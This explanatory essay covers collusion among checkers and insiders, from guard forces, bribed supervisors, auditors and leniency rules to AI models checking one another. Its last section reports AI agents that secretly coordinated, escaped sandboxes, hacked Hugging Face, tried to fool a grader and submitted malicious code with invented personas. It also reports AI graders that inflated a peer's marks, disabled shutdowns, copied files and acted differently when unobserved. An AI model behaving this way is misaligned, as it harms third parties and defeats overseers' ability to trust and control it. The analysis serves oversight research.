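Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a security force that hires more guards whenever security seems too low. In the simulation, insiders alone were enough to make the policy backfire. Shirking made things worse. Overconfidence did no harm by itself but left the system more exposed to insiders. The finding that insiders alone were enough depends heavily on the assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. An agency that also hired more supervisors might avoid the problem.

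The most detailed reply is by Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn agrees that guards affect one another and adds to Sagan's list, noting that hurried hiring can mean weaker background checks. But he argues that Sagan's conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn works through cases in which each additional guard instead leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness.

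| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first column of results, the guard force performs best with two guards and is useless with six. Bunn finds this implausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't think those forces are useless. That is a fair argument against a total collapse in performance, but managers could easily overlook a gradual decline because real attacks are so rare.

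Bunn proposed measuring how a guard force's size affects its performance in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. But guards know when a test is taking place, so they are less likely to shirk than on an ordinary night. Mock attacks by outsiders also don't show how many guards are disloyal. In 2017 Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

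Bunn also argues that a larger force can cope better with an insider. If five guards face three attackers, one traitor among the guards may decide the outcome, but among 20 guards a traitor would matter much less. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule.

The formula for pairs shows roughly how much that rule helps. Five guards who work alone have a 4.9% chance of including an insider, who could then act unchecked. If 20 guards work in ten fixed pairs, the chance that both members of at least one pair are insiders is only 0.1% if the guards are independent. With a correlation of 0.1 within pairs, the chance is 1.1%, still much lower than the risk with five lone guards. With a correlation of 0.5 it reaches 4.9%, so the 15 extra guards do not reduce the chance that an insider can act unchecked.

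## Why checkers collude, and what has made them report

The chance that two people fail together depends partly on what each stands to gain. A clerk who would never steal may still keep quiet for a share of the money, and may report the same thief if reporting pays better. Economists treat the checker as comparing an offer from the employer with one from the person being checked, and ask what the employer must offer to get the checker to report.

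### An owner, a supervisor and a worker

The standard model comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper published in a journal in revised form the next year. In the model, an owner hires a worker to make parts and a supervisor to check them. The worker chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes good parts more likely but doesn't guarantee them. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived. The supervisor tests a sample and counts the faulty parts, but can report a different number to the owner.

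If the owner can see every payment between the worker and the supervisor, the owner can simply pay the supervisor a fixed salary whatever the report contains. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can trust the count and pay the worker less when it is high.

This stops working once the worker can pay the supervisor in secret. Each reported fault costs the worker money, so the worker will pay to keep it out of the report, and the supervisor's salary is the same either way. In Tirole's extreme case, the pair agree in advance to share whatever the owner pays them, and the owner can learn the quality of the parts only from the report. The supervisor is then useless, and the owner would do better not to hire one. If other evidence of quality turns up later, such as customer complaints, the owner can make the reports somewhat more honest by tying the supervisor's pay to that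 evidence.

Collusion also does no harm if the supervisor keeps whatever profit the work makes, because hiding a fault would then cost the supervisor money. But few supervisors can bear that much risk.

Tirole expected most of the hidden rewards for collusion to be favours rather than cash. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly mostly sided with their workers and that it was hard to get information from them about their workshops. The foremen probably needed their workers' goodwill every day and dealt with head office much less often.

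### How large a reward has to be

The owner can counter a bribe by making reporting worth more to the supervisor. Suppose hiding a fault is worth 100 to the worker, and any bribe loses 30% of its value when it changes hands, perhaps because the pair must disguise it as a gift that the supervisor values at less than it cost. The worker will pay at most 100, of which the supervisor gets 70, so a reward of more than 70 for reporting the fault beats any bribe the worker would offer.

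The assumption that a bribe loses some of its value when it is paid is a later simplification. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes it to a 1992 paper by Tirole, and argues that the supervisor's dislike of risk, which was already in the earlier model, can explain such losses.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the owner discovers the cover-up and fines the supervisor 150. The fine costs a silent supervisor 30 on average, so the bribe is really worth 40, and a reward of 40 is enough. In general:

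reward ≥ V(1 − k) − dF

Here V is what hiding the fault is worth to the worker, k is the share of a bribe lost in transfer, d is the chance of discovering a cover-up, and F is the fine.

Making bribes harder to pass can lower the required reward as much as the fine does. If 60% of the bribe were lost instead of 30%, the reward would again fall to 40, with no fine. Punishing the worker more severely raises the required reward. If a heavier penalty doubled the value of hiding the fault to 200, the reward without a fine would have to rise from 70 to 140. An employer who makes theft a sacking offence therefore gives thieves a reason to offer checkers larger bribes.

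Some evidence suggests that rewards work outside the model. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Much of health care's revenue comes from the government, and American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in many other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. But in a laboratory experiment by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), where the researchers controlled the rewards, money also made participants more likely to report a law-breaking manager.

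### False accusations, threats and looking away

The main objection to rewards is that they also pay for false accusations. In the example, the reward of 40 that stops cover-ups of faults also encourages the supervisor to invent them. If the owner exposes 20% of the invented faults and fines the supervisor 150 for each one exposed, the fines average 30 per invented fault, so the supervisor still makes an average profit of 10 on each.

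In theory, a larger fine solves this. Suppose the expected fine is the same for a cover-up and a false accusation. The reward must be at least 70 minus the expected fine to prevent cover-ups, and no more than the expected fine to prevent false accusations. Both conditions can hold only if the expected fine is at least 35, which requires a fine of at least 175 if the chance of discovery is 20%. In practice, false accusations may be easier to discover, because the accused worker will protest, whereas nobody involved in a cover-up has a reason to complain.

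A supervisor can also demand money from an honest worker by threatening a false report. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) note that honest people often have to pay bribes, although simple models predict otherwise. They add that when the owner can verify only some reports, a large enough reward leads the supervisor to report everyone.

Rewards may also fail if the worker can take revenge on the checker. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers an employer who acts on a checker's reports. If the employer steps in only after a report, the worker knows the checker made it, and the threat of revenge keeps the checker quiet. The paper proposes that the employer also investigate some people nobody has reported and delay acting on some reports. This wastes effort but lets a checker deny having reported anyone.

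A supervisor may also take money for not looking at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the owner can ignore it if checking is likely to produce information with little effort. The intuition is that a supervisor who can easily find faults, and earns a reward for each, gives up a lot of money by not looking. When checking takes days and usually finds nothing, a much smaller bribe is enough.

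### Secret and varied rewards

A worker who knows what the checker earns also knows how large a bribe to offer. Ortner and Chassang show that an employer can save money by varying checkers' pay and keeping each checker's pay secret from the workers they check.

In their model, the checker loses the job if the employer discovers a false report. Suppose a crime is worth 100 to the worker, a report would cost the worker 200, and the employer discovers 20% of false reports. Wages here mean what the checker earns above what another job would pay. If every checker earns 500, lying costs a checker 100 on average, so the smallest bribe a checker would accept is 100, which is all the worker gains from the crime. If the wage is lower and the worker knows what it is, the crime is profitable.

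Now suppose the employer pays 500 to half the checkers, chosen at random, and nothing extra to the others. A tiny bribe succeeds only with the checkers who get nothing extra. The worker gains 100 if the bribe succeeds and loses 100 if it fails, so on average the worker makes nothing. A bribe of 100 succeeds with everyone but leaves no profit. The employer has prevented the crime at an average wage of 250 instead of 500. The best possible spread of wages between 0 and 500 lowers the average to about 153.

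The checkers can't easily undo this by revealing their pay. A badly paid checker would claim to be well paid to get a larger bribe, so the worker has no reason to believe it. Ortner and Chassang compare the scheme to Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who can't tell an undercover officer from an ordinary inspector is in much the same position as a worker who can't tell how well a checker is paid.

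The savings depend on the checkers being alike in other respects. If they already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, the worker is already unsure who will accept one, and varying their pay can make bribery more likely. Suppose most checkers are just reluctant enough to refuse the usual bribe. Cutting the pay of some would lead many of them to accept it, while raising the pay of others would lead only a few more to refuse. Ortner and Chassang prove that varied pay is still better than equal pay if the worker's best bribe under equal pay is no more than half the penalty for the crime.

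Staff may also resent unequal pay for equal work. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest varying how closely the employer re-examines each checker's reports, which makes little difference to an honest checker. They support these ideas with proofs and a few real-life parallels rather than a trial.

They also warn against judging a new scheme by the total number of reports, because that number may rise either when there is more crime or when checkers hide less of it.

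### Pairs who lie together

In Tirole's model, the supervisor covers for the worker in return for a payment. Laboratory experiments suggest that many people will lie for a partner who pays them nothing, and that working together may itself encourage lying.

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, put German participants in pairs. The first person rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the two reports matched, each person received that many euros, so two sixes earned €6 each. Otherwise neither got anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could catch them lying.

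Honest pairs would match in about one round in six. Weisel and Shalvi also varied the second person's pay and had 36 people each play both parts alone.

| Condition | Average matches in 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest reports | 3.3 |
| Both earn the matching number | 16.3 |
| Second person earns €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| One person plays both parts | 11.0 |
| Second person earns €1 whether or not they match | 8.3 |

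The condition in the last row is the closest to a checker on a fixed salary. Fixed pay halved the number of matches, but there were still more than twice as many as honest reporting would produce, so some people lied purely for their partner's benefit. Weisel and Shalvi calculate that fixed pay cut the payer's excess cost due to lying by 78%.

Pairs also coordinated without talking. In one pair, both people had reported fours for five rounds. The first then reported another four, and the second reported a six. They both lost the round, but Weisel and Shalvi read the six as a suggestion to move to higher numbers. In all five pairs where the first person reported a six every time, the second reported a match every time. The second person did this in only five of the other 15 pairs.

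The original result now looks unusually high. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled data from 10,923 participants in 123 experimental conditions. In versions of the die game where both partners earned the same amount, second players reported matches in 52% of rounds on average, compared with 81.5% in Weisel and Shalvi's main condition. Wouda, Bijlstra and colleagues (2017), who repeated the experiment in *The collaborative roots of corruption?*, also stressed how much the setting matters.

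The evidence that partners influence each other held up well. When the first player reported only sixes, 68% of second players matched every time, compared with 26% when the first player was less blatant. When researchers pair strangers at random, dishonest people can't seek each other out, so the partners' failures become linked during the game.

Lying also increased over the rounds. Pairs whose first player opened with a six went on to collect 52% of the maximum they could gain by lying, compared with 20% for other pairs. Leib and colleagues conclude that organisations should act on early signs of dishonesty. That seems sensible, though some of those first players would probably have lied throughout, whatever their partner did.

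Other results are less consistent. Across all the experiments, Leib and colleagues found no significant effect of whether partners had the same financial interest, which casts some doubt on fixed pay as a general remedy. Groups lied less when the lie hurt a third party rather than the researchers' budget. They collected 47% of the possible gain in laboratory studies but 13% in field studies. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the blog Data Colada, gives a reason for caution about all such averages. It criticises a different review of dishonesty research for combining experiments too unlike each other for the average to mean much. Leib and colleagues' data also vary widely, from 33% of the possible gain in the die game to 9% in a group puzzle task.

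Few of these experiments involve a checker in the usual sense. In the die game, the second player never sees the first player's die, and so can only suspect a lie. In the game in the review that comes closest, a player rolls a die and claims a prize, a partner finds out whether the claim is true, and the player can offer the partner money to approve it. Only 288 of the 10,923 participants played this game.

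Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied what checkers gain socially from being lenient. Participants could cheat when reporting their own performance, and each had a leader who could check the report. Participants rated leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and later trusted them with more money. A second study found this effect when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it was at the leader's expense. Goodwill may therefore reward a lenient checker as a bribe would, even if nobody offers one.

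### Requiring two people to approve

Organisations also use the two-person rule to prevent bribery. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested the rule in a standard corruption game and found that it increased corrupt behaviour. The pairs exchanged messages before deciding, and arguments about making money tended to displace arguments about the harm to others.

Schikora's experiment tested two people who confer and reach one decision, whereas two payment clerks act separately. Leib and colleagues' review gives some evidence that this difference matters. Groups that made a joint decision collected about 50% of the possible gain from lying, compared with 33% for groups whose members decided in turn, though the gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Having each approver record a decision before talking to the other should avoid much of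 what went wrong in Schikora's experiment.

*Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the two-person rule to the people offering the bribe instead. Requiring two of them made no difference in a single game but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* lists the two-person rule among six common anti-corruption measures that have been criticized as costly, ineffective or even counterproductive. The experiments are too few and too different to show that two approvers are generally worse than one, but they show that adding a second person can backfire even when nobody has chosen an accomplice in advance.

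### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required many factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. An auditor who reported high readings could expect to lose the client.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories. They left the old system in place for about half of them, chosen at random. For the others, they made several changes at once:

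- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, which was higher than the usual market price.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. This pattern is hard to explain as carelessness, because careless errors would fall on both sides of the limit.

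Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of punishment by the regulator.

Factories got the new system at random, so the researchers can credit these improvements to the package as a whole. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

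We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed, because the treated factories got them all together. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing a lenient auditor or dropping a strict one, and central payment stopped them from withholding the fee. Either change alone would have left the factory with some influence over the auditor, so the two may have worked better together than separately. But neither gave an auditor a reason to refuse a direct bribe or to take the measurements carefully. The repeat readings did, by creating a risk of discovery like the 20% chance in the reward example. The higher fee may have helped too, because an auditor can't do a proper job for less than it costs.

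The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year, so it can't explain any improvement in the first. Comparing the two years hints at its effect, but by the second year auditors had also had longer to get used to the repeat readings, and the year of the bonus was not chosen at random. The fall in pollution presumably depended on a regulator willing to act on the auditors' reports.

A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of random assignment. Italian local governments used to choose their own auditors, until a new law replaced this with a lottery. Existing auditors finished their terms at different times, so some municipalities switched earlier than others. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared them and found that municipalities with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by about 9%. The lottery also brought in auditors from further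 away, who may have had fewer local friends, so part of the effect could be due to distance. A larger surplus is also only indirect evidence that auditors became more honest.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Rewards and random assignment are meant to prevent collusion, while leniency is meant to break up existing collusion by letting the first conspirator who confesses go free while the others face the full penalty.

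Suppose a thief and a checker would each make another 30 by carrying on, with a 10% chance of being caught and fined 100 each. Carrying on is then worth 20 to each on average. Without leniency, confessing costs 100, so neither has a reason to do it. With leniency, the first to confess pays nothing, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. Each then does better to confess, even without feeling guilty, if they think there is more than about a 29% chance that the other will.

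Jerry Whitworth had no such guarantee when he wrote anonymously to the FBI about the Walker ring, and he gave up.

Most of the evidence concerns cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. The US Justice Department had offered leniency since 1978, but at its own discretion, and received about one application a year. In 1993 it made immunity automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and applications rose to more than one a month. Knowing in advance that they would get immunity seems to have mattered a great deal to companies.

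More confessions don't necessarily mean fewer cartels. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tracked the number of cartels the department discovered over 20 years. Discoveries jumped after the 1993 change, then fell below their earlier level. Miller argues that we would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, and his estimates imply that the rate at which new cartels formed fell by roughly 60%. The later fall in discoveries could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better, which is hard to rule out because the data contain only discovered cases.

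*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) used a laboratory market in which the researchers could see every cartel, including those that would have stayed hidden in real life. Leniency reduced the number of cartels that formed, but those that survived kept prices high. When the first to confess received a reward as well as immunity, prices fell to the competitive level.

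Applications for leniency from cartel members fell by more than half worldwide between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. One common explanation is that customers can still sue a company that confesses, so immunity from the regulator is worth less than it appears. A bribed checker might likewise stay silent if confessing would keep them out of prison but end their career.

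A badly designed leniency rule can also make bribery more reliable, a risk specific to deals between two people (Buccirossi and Spagnolo, 2006, *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*). Someone who pays a bribe normally can't force the other side to deliver. But if the payer would lose little enough by confessing, they can threaten to confess unless the checker keeps the bargain. The threat isn't credible if the payer would still lose too much, so the details of the rule matter.

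In a magazine article, Leib recommends both forgiving whistleblowers for their own part in wrongdoing and having zero tolerance for even small lies. An organisation that does both should probably promise forgiveness explicitly, because its staff may otherwise remember only the zero tolerance.

### Moving checkers around

Rotation makes it harder for a checker and a worker to build trust. A secret deal has no contract, so each side relies on the other wanting to keep dealing. Tirole used this to explain why organisations sometimes prefer outside consultants and mobile civil servants to people who have worked together for years.

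In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-corruption Policy*, Abbink (2004) used a bribery game to test whether rotating staff reduces corruption. One player could send money to another, who played a public official and could return the favour with a decision that hurt everyone else. Some players kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners every round. Changing partners cut bribes by almost half and harmful decisions by about two-thirds. Some bribery remained because some officials returned favours even to people they would probably not meet again.

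Evidence from real work comes from a bank in Argentina, where loan officers both managed their borrowers and rated how likely those borrowers were to repay. An officer who had approved a bad loan therefore had a reason to hide it. The bank normally moved officers to new borrowers after three years. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) found that officers who expected a move soon gave more accurate ratings and reported more bad news. They did this before anyone replaced them, because admitting a problem did less damage to their careers than letting a successor find it.

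Rotation has drawbacks. New checkers know less about the work and need time to learn what is normal, and each rotation gives a patient spy another chance of drawing a disloyal reviewer. The loan officers feared exposure because their successors had no reason to protect them, but at Malmstrom, new lieutenants arrived regularly and joined in the cheating.

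## What AI models have done when they could check or help one another

The experiments on bribes, partners and rotation all used people. Research on AI models in similar positions is newer, and most of it has found failures without collusion. Models make the same mistakes as one another, and teams of them leave problems for others to fix. In two incidents in July 2026, agents helped each other break rules, but none of them had the job of checking another. The closest evidence of a colluding monitor comes from experiments in which a model graded another model that faced shutdown if it failed.

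### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. Knight and Leveson had counted programs as failing together even when their wrong answers differed.

One data set covered 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

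Other things being equal, two models from the same developer agreed on their mistakes more often, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. Faulty questions may explain part of this. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will tend to give the same correct answer, which the test will count as a shared mistake.

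Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A customer who bought one to check the other would have had almost no warning of these shared errors.

Developers often use one model as a judge of another's answers. Earlier studies had found that such judges favour their own outputs, and an obvious remedy is to choose a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether that is enough. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise simply because both models are good. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time, independently. Both will be right on 81% of questions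 and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. If the results actually match on 91%, the models have covered half the distance between 82% and 100%, and their similarity is 0.5:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This is an older formula. Goel and colleagues' version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

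Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. But the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

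Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates who resemble them. Shared errors explain the result at least as well as favouritism does. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model, and models similar to the judge give that answer more often. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related models, and underrated more accurate ones. We would expect both errors from a judge that grades other models' answers by comparing them with its own.

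The models in these two studies are now old, but newer ones may well be more alike, since Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

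Instead of having the models vote, a law firm could have asked a lawyer to review every question on which any two models disagreed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so at most 1.6% would have gone unreviewed with every model wrong. But the lawyer would also have had to review many questions that most of the models had answered correctly.

Almost all of this evidence comes from exam questions, where nobody is trying to make the judge accept a wrong answer. It is good evidence that models' failures are linked, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor would miss sabotage.

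### Teams that leave safety to someone else

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent working alone with a team of nine agents, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

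No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so treating the 27 patients needed for the first goal would already bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in order to save money.

In the team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, one for each coding agent. The coding agents could not message each other. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught fewer of the sepsis cases than the lone agent's did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

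A second task reversed part of this order. The agents had to write a program that recommends news articles, and the most-read articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a model's behaviour in one team from its behaviour in another, or from its general ability.

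To find out why teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run. It noted whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, lone agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, and only 4 points remained once the researchers adjusted for them.

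That percentage may be somewhat too high. The model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which could have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The researchers also tried to improve the teams. In one version, the manager made one coding agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file. In another, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing the work. The table compares these versions with the ordinary team on the sepsis task.

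| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Share of gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 points | 62% |

The gain from the group chat may have been due to chance. The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program without leading any of them to test the whole program. The safety lead worked inconsistently on two of the models. The combination was the most reliable.

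Neither adding reviewers nor changing the agents' instructions reliably closed the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coding agent its own reviewer, having the coding agents review each other, and having the manager review everything. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and, in a separate version, told every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety. Extra checkers helped less than a single agent with a clear responsibility and the power to act on it, which fits the usual remedy for diffusion of responsibility among people.

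However, the results fit diffusion of responsibility only loosely. Each coding agent had instructions to build one part, and developers usually want an agent to stay within its instructions. Some agents noticed the harm to patients but explained it away or left it to others. Nothing suggests that these agents kept quiet to benefit another agent, although their silence looks like a colluding checker's from the outside. Anthropic made all five models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

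### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Agents can also work together against the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Instead, the agents found a way to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test.

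According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had switched off filters that block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full ability. The tests also ran without the automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to Codex users and without the monitors that read models' reasoning. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that OpenAI disabled monitoring intentionally. OpenAI says only that it had not extended those safeguards to all its internal tests. Its general security monitoring was still on, and an alert from it on July 19 led staff to discover what had happened.

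The test made cheating attractive because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, 93% were among those 198. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised contact between agents grew out of this training in collaboration.

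Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to prepare METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they point out. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the channel between July 7 and 13.

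The agents divided up the work, and some put their own tasks aside to gather access or information for the group. One agent recognised that a step was unauthorised and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. Anderson reports that agents also cited what their peers were doing as a reason to carry on. The lieutenants at Malmstrom had similarly taken their standards from the colleagues already there.

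Some agents read the messages, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson, writing on the day OpenAI published its account, knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the others. In OpenAI's examples, some agents did try to stop the others, but none alerted a person.

The workers coordinated explicitly, by exchanging messages. No agent had the task of reviewing another, so the incident is not a case of a monitor covering for the model it watched. It does show that many instances of one model can go wrong together. Anderson argues that when one instance starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others in that situation are likely to follow. Anderson also points out that agents probably found the channel only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The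 1,200 agents were therefore not a random sample, and we can't infer from their number how likely an ordinary instance was to join in.

The agents did have one checker, the automated grader that scored the test. Many had already obtained an answer by cheating but believed the grader would check how they got it. According to Greenblatt, they spent days trying to make it accept their cheating. OpenAI says its version of the grader did not check how answers were obtained, so the effort gained them nothing. The agents were trying to deceive the grader rather than win its cooperation. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

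People had earlier chances to stop the activity. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the messages. On June 27, security staff traced suspicious activity to the test and advised that it did not need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp why the messages mattered, and the tests resumed two days later. To stop the activity, a monitor would have had to raise an alarm that these people took more seriously than the earlier signs.

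OpenAI has since also run its automatic reviewer on records of the incident. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Because the reviewer is itself an AI model, this is some evidence that models don't cover for each other by default. But it read the records after the event, and no agent asked it for help.

### The British tests of Mythos 5

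A second incident happened later that month at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination not available to the public.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts and other things it had left behind, which later agents found and used. As in the OpenAI case, the coordination was between agents that had no duty to check each other. Its scale was much smaller, since most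 of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

That agent also tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, and it invented other people to press for approval. The human reviewer, who had no connection with the agent and nothing to gain from the challenge, refused.

AISI had no dedicated real-time monitor for the tests. Its general security monitoring raised an alert on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI warns against reading too much into a few events under unusual conditions. Some of the instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although it also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI also can't say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people rather than a simulation.

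### Models that graded a colleague

Few studies have tested a model as a checker with a reason to be lenient. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) corrected one kind of collusion in models trained to collude. The other kinds then became much less common but did not disappear.

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether AI models would protect other AI agents without being trained or asked to. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tasks that affected another agent. In one task, the model marked 20 pieces of the other agent's work, and the agent would be shut down if its score fell below a threshold. The researchers had chosen work that deserved to fail. In other tasks, the model had access to the shutdown settings or to the files that the other agent needed to survive.

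The model learned only how its past work with the other agent had gone, for example from a company file that gave a trust score out of 10. All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating its marks, disabling the shutdown or copying its files to another server, at rates of up to 99%. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graders appeared to mark accurately when they thought people were watching, and acted to save the other agent when they thought nobody was.

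The protection was stronger when the trust score was 9.5 than when it was 2.1, which suggests that the relationship influenced the grader. But a high trust score is also evidence of reliability, so a grader might in good faith give a colleague the benefit of the doubt on borderline work, although this is a much weaker excuse for a model that disables a shutdown.

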